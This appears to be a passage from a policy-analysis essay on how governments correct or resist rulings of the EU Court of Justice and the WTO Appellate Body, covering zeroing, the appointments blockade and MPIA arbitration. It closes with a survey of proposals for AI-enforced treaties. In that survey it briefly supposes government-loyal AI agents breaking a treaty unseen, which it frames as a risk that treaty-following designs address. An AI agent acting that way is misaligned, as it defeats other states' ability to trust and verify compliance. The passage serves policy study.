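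Legislators can therefore sometimes change the effect of a treaty-based ruling by qualified majority, but only as far as the judges will accept. This in effect gives the Court a veto over attempts to override its own rulings. After *Watts*, governments could limit what they paid for a patient's operation abroad, but they did not challenge the principle that the treaty's rules on services cover public hospitals.

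Rulings on secondary law are easier to change. In August 2025 the Court held that a member state could not treat a country as safe for returning asylum seekers if the country was unsafe for some groups of people. EU legislators had already agreed on a regulation that would allow exceptions for such groups from June 2026 at the latest.

On this record, governments seldom reverse a contested ruling completely, but they partly correct rulings often enough that the practical effects of any one ruling may not last. The Court's general doctrines are more likely to last, since governments have never repealed direct effect, primacy or the Court's broad reading of the treaty's market freedoms.

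### Why governments did not attack the Court's authority

In *Who Are the "Masters of the Treaty"?*, the political scientist Karen Alter (1998) asks why governments let those doctrines stand. She argues that they never wanted the legal system the Court built. The negotiators created the preliminary reference procedure so that national judges could ask the Court about the meaning and validity of Community law, and they did not expect private people to use it to challenge national laws. By the time governments felt the effects, they could not agree on how to take the power back.

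Part of the explanation is that politicians facing an election care about the harm a ruling will soon do them, whereas judges can establish a principle now and apply it years later. The Court announced the primacy of EU law in 1964, in a case about Italy's nationalisation of its electricity industry. The judges found that the nationalisation did not breach the treaty provisions that individuals could invoke, so Italy had no unwelcome result to resist. Charles de Gaulle did ask for changes to the Court's powers in 1968, according to his former prime minister Michel Debré, but the other governments would not renegotiate the treaty, especially at France's request.

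In a dispute over an import tax, the German government solved its immediate problem but lost in the long run. In 1966 the Court gave a ruling that led to hundreds of thousands of refund claims. The finance ministry declared the ruling invalid and told customs officials and tax courts to ignore it, but the lower tax courts refused. Government lawyers then argued that the tax fell under a different treaty article, which gave individuals no enforceable rights. The Court agreed, the claims failed and the government dropped its protest. But individuals could still enforce the article applied in the 1966 ruling, and later litigants used it against Germany and other states.

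The tax courts' refusal is central to Alter's argument. Once national courts enforced the Court's rulings, governments had to answer with legal arguments or change the law. Changing the Court's powers required unanimity, and the governments were divided. Small states liked a court in which each judge had one vote and a large country could lose to a small one. Germany had long favoured a more federal Europe. Britain and France resisted expanding the Court's powers but could not reduce those it already had.

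Governments could not easily control the Court through appointments either. Each chose its own judge, usually with little regard for the candidate's opinions on integration. The Court publishes no dissents, so a government cannot tell how its judge voted.

The most serious challenge to the Court came at the conference of 1996–97 that produced the Amsterdam Treaty. British critics of the EU wanted a political body to be able to veto or delay rulings. The other governments would not reopen the Court's existing powers, so Britain proposed much weaker changes. States could appeal against a ruling, but only to the same court. The treaty would limit damages against governments that had acted in good faith, and would expressly allow the Court to limit the effect of its rulings on the past, which it could already do. The other governments rejected all of these proposals. In March 1996, the month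 the conference opened, the Court ruled that Britain could owe damages to Spanish fishing companies and Germany to a French brewery.

The same governments were able to limit the Court's new powers. In the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, they gave it a role in asylum and migration but allowed only the highest national courts to refer questions on those subjects. They also barred it from ruling on national decisions about public order and security. Without an agreement, the Court would have had no role in these fields, so the reluctant states had the stronger position. In the older fields, the Court kept its powers if governments failed to agree, which explains why they could limit its new powers but not its existing ones. Governments later agreed to remove most of the Amsterdam limits in the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009.

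Alter's account does not prove that judges ignored the threats. Federico Mancini, a judge on the Court, wrote in 1995 that it had retreated from activism. He attributed the retreat to public hostility during the Maastricht debates, criticism from Germany, and two Maastricht protocols, on pensions and on Danish property law. If he was right, overriding the Court on one narrow point may have made judges more careful about others. Larsson takes a middle position in his 2016 dissertation, *Minoritarian Activism*, arguing that the Court can go against most governments if at least a minority supports it, but risks a backlash when governments unite against it.

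### The court-decision trap

Political scientist Gerda Falkner uses the term "court-decision trap" for an extreme case in which governments cannot undo a treaty-based ruling even when all of them oppose it. Martinsen and Falkner (2011) illustrate it in *Social Policy* with patients who seek treatment in another member state.

In April 1998 the Court held in *Kohll* and *Decker* that Luxembourg's health insurers could not require prior approval for dental treatment or spectacles just because the patient bought them abroad. Governments had thought health care was outside the EU's reach, because the treaty made its organisation and delivery a national responsibility. Germany's health minister warned of a long-term danger to the country's health system, and there were calls for a treaty amendment. Governments did not pursue one when they negotiated the Treaty of Nice. Many told themselves that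 the rulings concerned only small purchases, or only countries like Luxembourg where patients paid first and claimed the money back.

The Court removed these reasons for comfort one at a time. In 2001 it applied the same principles to Dutch hospital care, which patients received without paying directly. The state could still require patients to get approval in advance, but it had to judge the treatment by international medical standards and could not refuse if the patient faced undue delay at home. In 2003 the Court held that patients needed no advance approval for care outside hospitals. In *Watts* (2006) it extended the principles to the tax-funded British health service, and in 2007 it rejected a Greek ban on reimbursing patients for treatment in foreign private hospitals.

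When the Commission proposed a directive on the subject, only two or three governments supported it. In December 2009 ten states, including Spain and Poland, still had enough votes to block a compromise. But a majority had come to prefer legislation, because without it the judges would go on making the rules. The Parliament's rapporteur, John Bowis, warned that if politicians left policy to the lawyers, they would just have to pay the unpredictable bills. The directive followed in 2011, and Larsson counts it as an override. It gave governments a cap on costs and more room for planning, but it also put into legislation a cross-border right they had never meant to create.

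Martinsen and Falkner describe this as integration against the will of all the governments. If so, Scharpf's trap cannot explain it, because governments that all want the same change can meet a unanimity requirement. In 1998 governments seem to have left the rulings in place because they gave the matter low priority and thought they could live with the outcome. Each may also have worried about the effort of ratification. By the time they took the problem seriously, they no longer agreed on how to solve it.

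Their other example is a better test because the governments did act. During the 1970s and 1980s the Court extended EU social security rules to benefits for people on low incomes, which governments had tried to keep separate. People could then keep these benefits when they moved to another member state. In 1992 the governments unanimously adopted a regulation listing certain benefits that people could claim only where they lived. This too was a partial override, because migrants from other member states kept the right to claim these benefits.

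The Court at first accepted the change, and in 1997 and 1998 it let Britain keep disability benefits on the list. Governments kept adding benefits, but in 2001 the Court ruled that Austria and Luxembourg had listed benefits that did not belong there. The Commission used those rulings to push for a shorter list, and in 2005 legislators removed about 40 benefits. The Commission then challenged several of the remaining ones in court, and in 2007 the judges struck out British, Finnish and Swedish benefits, including two that Britain thought the Court had already approved. By then the governments' override had lasted 15 years, but the list had shrunk.

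### Ways around an override

A government that dislikes a ruling can often read it narrowly or compensate the people who won, which is easier than persuading its partners to change the law. Alter notes that such responses can leave the national policy almost unchanged without changing the Court's doctrine. Martinsen and Falkner found that most countries still had not fully implemented the *Jaeger* ruling on doctors' hours, because doing so would have been very expensive.

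In *Resistance against the Court of Justice of the European Union*, Hofmann (2018) concludes that resistance to the Court's rulings is more common than its reputation suggests. National officials and judges sometimes fail to comply, and governments limit the practical effect of whole lines of rulings. Hofmann argues that these workarounds protect the Court from a serious attack. A government that can tolerate a ruling has less reason to spend years trying to overturn it. The ruling then remains in force, but its effect varies from country to country.

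Governments can also negotiate an opt-out before a ruling hurts them. The Danish protocol that Mancini mentioned lets Denmark keep its restrictions on buying second homes, which the Court might otherwise have struck down. Britain stayed outside the Maastricht agreement on social policy until a Labour government joined in 1997. Opt-outs need the other members' consent, but they are easier to grant than a general change because the other members can keep the rule.

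Most national constitutional courts have resisted in a different way, by accepting the primacy of EU law only with conditions and reserving the right to reject EU measures that exceed the powers their country transferred. Dyevre (2013), in *European Integration and National Courts*, compared 34 of the highest national courts to see why some attach more conditions than others. The only factor with a clear effect was whether a court could already review national legislation. Other possible explanations, including public support for the EU, showed only a weak relationship.

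Courts have occasionally acted on these reservations. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, cites the Czech *Holubec* and Danish *Ajos* decisions as cases in which national judges found that EU bodies had exceeded their powers. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court went further and rejected a Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases as incomprehensible. Nagy's *The Rebellion of Constitutional Courts* treats such decisions as part of a growing challenge to the idea that EU law always takes precedence over national law. Their direct effect has been modest so far. In the German case, the parliament and government accepted the Central Bank's further explanations, and the purchases continued. A national court cannot cancel a ruling for the other member states, but it can warn the Court of Justice that the national courts that usually enforce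 its rulings may stop cooperating.

Leaving the EU is the one response that needs nobody else's consent, but it requires a country to give up the most. The UK's departure in 2020 did not end all the Court's influence there. The Court still has authority over the EU rules that apply in Northern Ireland. In 2023 British ministers also wrote parts of its case law on equality at work into domestic law so that they would not lapse. These included a rule on whose pay workers can compare with their own.

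## Why WTO members did not overturn contested rulings, and how the Appellate Body stopped working

EU governments have corrected parts of some rulings, but WTO members have never adopted a binding interpretation, even though this formally requires only three-fourths of them, while an EU treaty amendment requires every member state. The written threshold alone cannot explain that difference. The most revealing case is the long dispute over "zeroing", a way of calculating anti-dumping duties. The United States lost repeatedly, failed to get the rules changed, and later cited the rulings as one of its reasons for blocking appointments to the Appellate Body.

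### How zeroing works

A company dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually the price at home. If dumped imports harm a domestic industry, WTO rules let the importing country charge an extra duty up to the difference between the two prices, called the margin of dumping. Export prices vary, so officials have to combine many comparisons into one margin.

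Suppose a foreign company makes four kinds of bed linen and sells each for $100 at home. It exports equal quantities of all four, at different prices:

| Product | Home price | Export price | Difference | Difference with zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| B | $100 | $90 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $100 | $110 | −$10 | $0 |
| D | $100 | $120 | −$20 | $0 |
| Total | $400 | $400 | $0 | $30 |

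The differences cancel out without zeroing, so the company owes no duty. When officials use zeroing, they count the differences for products C and D as zero instead of subtracting them. The total is then $30 on exports worth $400, which justifies a duty of 7.5%. Zeroing never lowers the margin, and raises it whenever a company sells some exports above the home price and others below that price.

Exporting countries object that zeroing can lead to a finding of dumping against a company whose average price is the same abroad as at home. The US government defends the practice in the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), which argues that governments may collect duties on the dumped goods alone and need not give credit for goods sold at higher prices.

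The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. Both the United States and the European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, used zeroing before and after governments concluded the agreement in the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO. The agreement also contains an unusual instruction that, if a provision has more than one permissible interpretation, adjudicators should accept a duty based on any of them. USTR argues that the Appellate Body ignored this instruction when it found that the agreement prohibited zeroing.

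### Three reactions to *Bed Linen*

India brought the first case, against European duties on its bed linen, although India used zeroing at the time. In March 2001 the Appellate Body ruled that the EC could not use zeroing when it compared average prices. The EC, the United States and Canada thought the judges had misread the agreement. They were among the world's largest traders, and the EC had tried to get a binding interpretation on another subject only two years earlier. Yet they made no joint attempt to reverse the ruling. Lamp used minutes of WTO meetings and interviews with former officials to find out why.

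The EC told other members that the ruling surprised and concerned it, but that it would comply promptly. It also offered to review its duties on other countries' goods and said it expected other governments to stop zeroing too. The law required neither the review nor a change by other governments, because the ruling bound only the EC and India, and only in that dispute. Some observers think that decades under the Court of Justice had made European officials comfortable with judges who develop the law.

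Canada's decision depended on its economic interests. Its steel producers wanted protection from cheap imports, while its lumber companies faced American anti-dumping duties. The ruling strengthened the lumber companies' position within the government, and Canada went on to challenge American zeroing. Canada's own customs officials were still using the method while its lawyers argued the case, and a panel member asked pointed questions about this.

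The United States never accepted the ruling. It believed that it had obtained the right to use zeroing in exchange for concessions in the Uruguay Round, and that the Appellate Body had now taken this right away. Asking the other members to restore it would have meant making concessions for the same right twice. Instead, the United States tried to persuade the adjudicators to change their minds. Lamp found no evidence that the United States ever considered seeking an authoritative interpretation on zeroing.

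The EC and the United States therefore held opposite views of what judges should do, but neither view gave them a reason to seek an override. The EC was willing to let the judges decide, and the United States thought it should not have to negotiate for a right it already had.

### The ban spreads

Governments may compare prices in three ways. They can compare an average domestic price with an average export price, individual domestic sales with individual export sales, or, in special circumstances, an average domestic price with individual export sales. *Bed Linen* covered only the first, and American officials hoped the Appellate Body would not restrict the other two.

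In 2004 Canada won its lumber case, which extended the ban on zeroing in comparisons of averages to the United States. One of the three panelists had sided with the United States. The United States then recalculated the duties by comparing individual sales. A panel unanimously accepted this, but the Appellate Body reversed the panel in 2006. Japan and Mexico won further cases in 2007 and 2008, and in 2016 a case about South Korean washing machines extended the ban to the third method of comparison.

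USTR counts five panels that disagreed with the Appellate Body about zeroing, and argues that the judges' reasons kept changing. The judges first relied on the word "all" in a phrase about comparing export transactions, a phrase found only in the rule on averages. When they later considered a method whose rule lacks that word, they decided they did not need it. This is a serious criticism of the reasoning, but it does not show that the members had agreed to allow zeroing.

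A panel ruled for the United States in the Mexican case by openly declining to follow the earlier decisions. On appeal, the Appellate Body held that panels should follow its interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. In principle a WTO ruling binds only the parties to the dispute, but with this approach each ruling came closer to changing the law for every member.

### How a ruling changes the price of a deal

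WTO negotiators expect a government that wants something to offer something in return. Before *Bed Linen*, governments that wanted to ban zeroing would have had to offer the United States a concession. The Appellate Body's ruling banned it and so reversed what Scharpf calls the default condition, which meant that the United States would have had to offer concessions to get zeroing back.

Suppose zeroing is worth 10 to the United States and costs the exporting countries 15 together. As long as the rules allow zeroing, the exporters can pay the United States between 10 and 15 to give it up, and both sides gain. Once adjudicators ban it, the exporters get the same result without paying. The United States will not buy back the right to use it, because it would have to pay at least 15 for something worth 10.

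Now suppose that zeroing is worth 15 to the United States and the exporters lose only 10 from it. After a ban, the United States could buy back the right to use zeroing for between 10 and 15, leaving both sides better off than under the ban. But the United States would still be worse off than before the ruling, by the amount of the payment. If it regards the ruling as a breach of the original bargain, it may refuse the deal on principle, even though it would gain from it. The price may also be far above 10, since every member can hold out for a concession of its own. A former Canadian official told Lamp that the cost to the United States would probably have been "horrendous".

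Negotiators say a government is "banking" a gain when it keeps the gain without giving anything in return. A Canadian negotiator explained that Canada had no reason to spend "negotiating coin for something we already had in our pocket". Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative in the first Trump administration, complained publicly that members had stopped negotiating because they could use lawsuits to win concessions they would never get at the negotiating table.

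Lighthizer's explanation fits Canada's behaviour, but it is incomplete. In 2003, two years after *Bed Linen*, a group of 14 members that included Japan, Brazil and Mexico proposed writing an explicit ban on zeroing into the agreement. The Appellate Body had then ruled on only one method, so a negotiated ban would have given the group more than the ruling had. As the judges extended the ban to other methods, the group had less to gain from negotiating.

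### The failed amendment of 2007–08

In June 2007 the United States proposed amending the Anti-Dumping Agreement to allow zeroing in all circumstances. The proposal was part of the Doha Round of trade negotiations, which had begun in 2001. That November, the chair of the anti-dumping talks suggested a compromise that would have allowed zeroing in some situations and banned it in others.

The compromise angered many members. By July 2008, 19 of them, including Brazil, China and Japan, had signed a statement against zeroing, and opponents cited the Appellate Body's rulings in support. Exporting countries would have gained from a partial ban before *Bed Linen*, but after seven years of favourable rulings they would have lost from one. The Doha Round broke down later that month over agriculture, which ended any chance of a deal. Lamp doubts that members would have reached one anyway.

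A lower threshold would probably not have helped the United States. The WTO then had just over 150 members, so about 39 could have blocked an authoritative interpretation under the three-fourths rule. The statement's 19 signatories, Canada and the EU's 27 states would have had 47 votes. Canada and the EU had not signed, but both had challenged American zeroing. The United States may not have won even a simple majority, because it had almost no allies left on the issue.

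Zeroing is weak evidence for the joint-decision trap, because most of the governments that took a position liked the ruling. The consensus rule still let them ignore American objections, since they could keep the ruling without American agreement.

### A power some negotiators never wanted used

Rulings that most members disliked are a better test. In 2000, during a dispute over a French ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body invited outside groups to apply for permission to submit legal briefs. Many governments were furious, and the members called a special meeting. The judges then rejected every application but still claimed the power to accept such briefs. The same year, a panel ruled that an Australian leather company had to repay a past subsidy in full, which also went further than most members thought the rules allowed.

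Lamp cites both as rulings that a large majority of members rejected, yet nobody formally proposed an authoritative interpretation to reverse either one. If members had been willing to vote, they might have reached the required three-fourths majority. But they decide by consensus in practice, so any government that liked a ruling could protect it. This fits the threshold explanation if the relevant threshold is consensus. The evidence is still indirect, because no proposal got far enough for anyone to block it. Governments may have expected a proposal to fail, or may have cared too little to try.

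Members have made only two formal proposals for authoritative interpretations, and neither was a response to a ruling. The EC made one in 1999, about the dispute settlement procedure, and South Korea made the other in 2020, about trade preferences for the poorest countries. The EC was prepared to force a vote, but the United States stopped it by arguing that the proposal was really an amendment. In 2001, the *Bed Linen* ruling gave the United States itself a reason to want an authoritative interpretation.

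The procedure also discourages governments from overturning rulings. Lamp identifies three requirements that GATT did not have. A member must start a separate process, propose its own interpretation and win broad support for it. Proposing an interpretation may be easier than it seems. The trade lawyers Claus-Dieter Ehlermann and Lothar Ehring have suggested that members could instead declare what a provision does not mean.

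Some negotiators wanted it to be this hard. Andrew Stoler, a senior American negotiator in the Uruguay Round who later became a deputy director-general of the WTO, told Lamp that the United States and some of its allies feared being outvoted by developing countries, which had the numbers to reinterpret the new agreements and undo their own concessions. He said the United States therefore wanted all of Article IX, which covers decision-making and interpretation, to be unusable.

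One participant recalled this in an email many years later, but the drafts support his account. The December 1991 draft simply gave members the authority to interpret the agreements and made majority voting the normal way to decide. The final text put consensus first and raised the threshold for interpretations to three-fourths. It also required a recommendation from the responsible council and prohibited interpretations that undermine the rules on amendment.

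If Stoler is right, the high threshold did what at least the United States wanted, which was to stop other members from rewriting the agreements. The United States saw those members as the main threat to its bargain and paid less attention to the adjudicators. But the same threshold also kept members from correcting the Appellate Body.

### Why members stopped giving guidance in advance

Governments might find it easier to clarify a rule before anyone has litigated it, because nobody yet has a victory to protect. WTO members have occasionally done this, as in 2001, when their ministers declared that the agreement on intellectual property should be read to support public health and access to medicines. But the declaration followed an unusually strong campaign by developing countries and activists, and richer countries needed support for a new round of trade talks.

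The WTO's technical committees looked like a more regular source of guidance. In 2012 the Appellate Body treated a committee's decision about international standards as a subsequent agreement among the members on the treaty's meaning, and used it to interpret the rules in a dispute over tuna labels. The United States objected that governments had never intended this. USTR later said such findings bypassed the procedure for authoritative interpretations, which it considers the only valid one.

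Governments became much more careful about what they approved in committees. In 2018 the chair of the committee on food safety and animal and plant health reported that everyone found a new catalogue useful, but the committee could not adopt it because members disagreed about whether it needed a disclaimer saying it had no legal effect. A working group of anti-dumping officials had been drafting good-practice recommendations since the 1990s. After the 2012 rulings, some delegations said they would never agree to another recommendation, and the group held its last meeting in October 2015. Officials could talk productively in a later group only on the understanding that it would keep no minutes and produce no documents.

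This makes the Appellate Body's position harder to judge. Critics said the judges should respect what members collectively wanted, and the judges were looking for evidence of that. But by giving legal weight to informal agreements, they made members less willing to reach them.

### The blockade of appointments

The United States tried several other ways to regain control. From 2002 it worked with Chile on proposals to let the parties to a dispute delete passages from a ruling by agreement. Other members feared that a powerful loser would pressure a weaker winner into removing the parts the loser disliked. A former American official told Lamp that nobody took seriously the idea that the United States might walk away. The United States also complied with rulings as narrowly as it could, so that other governments had to bring the same complaint again.

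The United States acted most effectively against the Appellate Body through the appointment procedure. The body's members served four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal. The Dispute Settlement Body had to fill each vacancy by consensus. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, and from 2017 it refused to let the selection of new members begin. *Developments around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), describes how terms ran out one after another from June 2017. On 11 December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal. That member's term ended a year later.

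WTO members needed consensus both to overturn a ruling and to fill a seat on the Appellate Body. Without it, rulings stayed in force but seats stayed empty, so a single government could protect any ruling it liked and could also shut down the Appellate Body by blocking appointments. The German spending programmes that Scharpf studied were similarly vulnerable because they needed new money every year.

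The EU's court is better protected, even though the member governments also appoint its judges by common accord. Under the court's statute, a judge normally stays in office until a successor takes over, so a single government cannot leave the court without judges by refusing to agree to new appointments. The Appellate Body had a weaker rule, which let departing members finish appeals they had already begun, and the United States objected to that too.

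### The American case and the replies

Much of the American case concerns procedure. USTR accuses the Appellate Body of missing its 90-day deadline for deciding appeals, reviewing facts when it had authority only over law, and giving opinions on questions it did not need to settle. USTR also objects to the "cogent reasons" approach, arguing that only the members can adopt interpretations that bind everyone.

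The other complaints are about the content of the law and include, besides zeroing, rulings that made it harder to act against subsidies from Chinese state-owned companies and to restrict sudden surges of imports. According to the report, judges had no right to fill gaps in the agreements, since negotiators may have left a gap where they could not agree. At the Dispute Settlement Body's meeting in October 2026, the United States listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 in which it believes the Appellate Body created new rights or obligations.

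Critics are right that the Appellate Body missed its deadline, but the rules put it in a difficult position. Until 2011 it asked the parties for permission when it needed more time. The losing side could in theory have refused and so blocked the ruling, regaining a veto that the WTO's founders had meant to abolish. After 2011 the judges stopped asking, which protected the ruling but meant that they missed the deadline without anyone's consent.

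USTR overstates its case when it writes that members have agreed on no substantive new rules since the WTO began, because an agreement on customs procedures and other trade formalities had been in force since 2017. Lamp thinks any ruling on zeroing would have disappointed somebody, but he partly agrees with the Americans. In his view, the Appellate Body failed to find a balance that both sides could accept because it seemed always to choose the reading that opened markets most. He blames the members as much as the judges, since the members could have corrected any ruling and never did.

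Other governments tried to address the procedural complaints. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision that would have restated the limits on the Appellate Body's role, including its deadline. The United States rejected the draft in December, just before appeals stopped. It would not agree to restate the existing rules until it knew why the judges had ignored them.

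The members that want the Appellate Body back argue that the treaty requires them to fill vacancies as they arise, whatever they think about reform. Colombia repeated this argument on behalf of 132 members in November 2026. According to the WTO, the United States replied that it could not let the Appellate Body operate fully while reform talks continued. If it ended the blockade first, it would lose most of its leverage in those talks.

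The blockade has also given the United States leverage to restore zeroing, which it could ask for in return for ending the blockade. John O'Neill, then a Canadian official, informally raised this trade with other delegations. When they said it was unrealistic, he answered that, realistically, they were not going to have an Appellate Body. Sabine Weyand, the European Commission's senior trade official, has also named zeroing as a possible subject for an authoritative interpretation. The United States has never said that it would accept such a trade.

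### Appeals into the void

Panels still hear cases, and members started 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). But the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can keep the report from ever taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody will hear. This practice, which trade lawyers call appealing into the void, gives the losing party back the veto it had under GATT.

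The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* listed 25 disputes with pending appeals at the end of 2022. By April 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Appellate Body*, governments had appealed 32 panel rulings to the Appellate Body when it could not hear them, including 11 in cases against the United States. The Third World Network reported that the United States filed another such appeal in early 2026, after losing to China over tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act.

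Other countries use the same tactic. The EU (2026) complained in February that Indonesia had repeatedly declined offers of arbitration and then appealed into the void against a ruling about raw materials. Some parties prefer to keep talking, as with China and Türkiye, which have asked the Dispute Settlement Body to delay a decision on a panel report about electric vehicles until 17 December 2026.

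Some WTO members have found a partial way around the American veto. WTO rules let the parties to a dispute settle it by arbitration if both agree, without any other government's consent. In 2020 the EU, China and others began using this rule to replace the missing appeals, through the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members promise in advance to take appeals against one another to arbitrators.

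MLex's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO’s alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025) put membership of the arrangement, known as the MPIA, at 58, covering 59.5% of world trade. MPIA members' *Supporting the rules-based multilateral trading system* (2026), a joint ministerial statement issued in March, listed 61 WTO members as participants, counting the EU and its 27 states separately. The list included Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States, India or Indonesia.

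The arrangement cannot help a member whose opponent has not joined it, unless the two make a separate agreement. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* examines the first two appeals that went to arbitration, which concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries and Turkish rules on medicines. Two cases are too few to show whether governments generally prefer arbitration to filing an appeal that the Appellate Body cannot hear. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years and hope that the arrangement will eventually cover every WTO member.

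### Proposals for reform

Lamp looks for a rule between GATT's veto over panel reports and the WTO's near-automatic adoption of them. Such a rule would let adjudicators settle disputes while members kept control of what the agreements mean. The table compares the main proposals, including one of his own.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What would happen if they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| "Consensus minus two" (1980s) | All GATT members except the two in the dispute would decide whether to adopt the report | The report would have no legal force |
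| US and Chilean proposals (from 2002) | The parties to the dispute could agree to delete passages | The passages would stay |
| Draft text of February 2024 | A group open to all members could recommend, by consensus, that adjudicators stop treating an interpretation as persuasive | The interpretation would stand, with a record of how many members held each view |
| Remand to the members, suggested by Lamp | All members would vote on a question that came up during a dispute | The option with the most votes would apply to that dispute, but only a three-fourths majority would settle the question for later cases |

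Under "consensus minus two", a losing government could have asked a friendly government to block the report. The remand procedure would do the most to stop governments from holding on to favorable interpretations, since an opponent could put the interpretation to a vote in the next dispute. But Lamp admits that the procedure is unrealistic because it would require members to start voting.

The draft text of 2024 came out of talks led by Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat. Members had set a deadline of 2024 to restore a working dispute system. Molina's text was more than 50 pages long but left appeals unresolved. A week after he presented it, reports emerged that Guatemala had dismissed him as deputy ambassador, and his talks ended. New talks under Usha Dwarka-Canabady of Mauritius also failed to produce an agreement before the deadline. Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026)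 reports no movement on dispute settlement since December 2024, and no meaningful outcome on reform from the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026.

By September 2026 members had agreed that they first needed to relearn how the system had developed and what they had already discussed. In October the United States objected when the chair tried to summarise members' positions, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). One information session that month covered making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void but require governments to accept important rulings without any right of appeal. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

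Some lawyers think members could appoint new judges by majority vote, as Pieter Jan Kuijper, a professor of international law, suggested in 2017. The Dispute Settlement Body must act by consensus, but the same governments also sit in the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences and can vote if consensus fails. Supporters argue that the General Council can step in during an emergency to keep the WTO working. Opponents answer that whenever the Council deals with disputes, it acts as the Dispute Settlement Body, so the consensus rule still applies.

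The 132 members that want appointments would easily win a vote, and they could also settle the legal question by authoritative interpretation. They hesitate mainly for political reasons. They are generally reluctant to vote, and the United States, the largest single contributor to the WTO's budget, could ignore the new judges or leave. One compromise would be to fill only some of the seven seats by vote, so that appeals could resume while the United States kept some leverage over the rest.

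In December 2022, WTO panels ruled that the United States could not justify its steel and aluminium tariffs on national security grounds. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases, so the rulings did not take effect. Two years later, it tried to use the power that Stoler says it wanted to be unusable, proposing an authoritative interpretation that would let each member judge for itself whether national security justifies its measures. Lamp finds it hard to imagine a successful reform of dispute settlement that does not address this demand. The United States would need other members' support to adopt the interpretation, though it needed none to block the 2022 rulings.

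### What happened to the rulings

Although appeals have ended, the Appellate Body reports that members adopted still bind the parties, and the Dispute Settlement Body still checks whether governments have complied. According to the WTO, the United States was still giving status reports in November 2026 on a case about Japanese steel that it had lost in 2001. Governments can also still cite the Appellate Body's interpretations in new disputes, but there are no longer appeal judges to insist that panels follow them.

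Because of the ban on zeroing, the United States stopped using the method in most of its calculations in 2012, but it kept it for some comparisons between average home prices and individual export sales. In April 2019 a panel in another dispute about Canadian lumber allowed zeroing in such a comparison, contrary to the Appellate Body's 2016 ruling. Canada appealed in June, but the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals before deciding the case. The panel's more permissive interpretation has therefore never taken effect, and the members have never overturned the ban.

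## What published plans for AI agreements say about interpretation and amendment

As far as the public record shows, no AI system yet enforces a treaty with authority to interpret it. Governments have also not agreed on a treaty to limit the most advanced AI, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes efforts to reach one as "still in very early stages". The only evidence on how an AI-enforced agreement might handle interpretation therefore comes from proposals, mostly by researchers. These show which questions their drafters have answered and which they have left for later, but they cannot show what governments would accept.

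### Three degrees of AI involvement

In its most modest role, AI gathers or sorts evidence and people decide what it means. An AI system might estimate from satellite images how much electricity a data centre uses, while officials decide whether the owner has broken a limit on AI training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys ways for one government to check on another, but does not cover collective decision-making or withdrawal. This omission is reasonable for a report on monitoring, because better evidence of what a state did does not settle what the treaty required.

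In a larger role, AI applies the rules to particular cases but must follow human rulings on what those rules mean. For example, an AI agent might refuse to start a training run because a tribunal has held that such runs are unlawful.

An AI has the most power over an agreement when its interpretation takes effect immediately, without a human ruling. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book about governance by blockchain, proposes writing treaties as smart contracts, which are programs that carry out their terms automatically when they receive certain data. A monitoring bot would report an abuse, and the contract could then deduct a fine. According to the book, it is hard to see how disputes could start under such a treaty, though international courts would still have some role if someone hacked the contract or a party had signed under duress.

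A bot has to interpret a treaty before it can report an abuse. Suppose a treaty fines states for interfering with undersea cables, and a ship's anchor damages one by accident. The bot must decide whether an accident counts as interference. If it decides that the accident counts, the state pays immediately and has to argue for its money back. *Farewell to Westphalia* suggests limiting the terms to what bots can judge. This would prevent some disputes, but it would rule out the deliberately vague wording that many treaties depend on.

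### How a treaty-following agent would decide

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the fullest account of AI interpreting a treaty. It proposes that governments use AI agents that follow instructions unless an action would breach a designated treaty. The proposal mainly addresses the risk that agents may be loyal to their government but indifferent to law. Such an agent might break a treaty because it expects its government to benefit, and other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered it to. Treaty-following agents could also reduce the need for inspections, which governments resist because inspectors may learn their secrets.

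In the simplest design, the agent writes out its legal reasoning before it acts. It looks for provisions that its plan might breach and considers what each could mean. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or earlier rulings and ranks the possible interpretations. It then estimates how likely the plan is to cause a breach, and refuses to act if the risk is above an acceptable limit.

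That limit affects how broadly the treaty applies in practice. Suppose an agent estimates a 20% chance that a planned cyber operation would breach the treaty. It would refuse if the limit were 10% and go ahead if it were 30%. A low limit can therefore make the agent follow a broad reading of the treaty that it considers probably wrong. The article suggests that the treaty, an arbitral body or some other text could set the limit, but does not choose among them.

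An agent's reading of the treaty would guide only its own conduct and would not bind other states, but it would take effect at once, because the agent either acts or refuses. The commitment would do little to constrain a government that could tell its agents to ignore any reading it found inconvenient. A government that thinks its agents have misread the treaty therefore needs another way to correct them.

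### Two methods of interpretation

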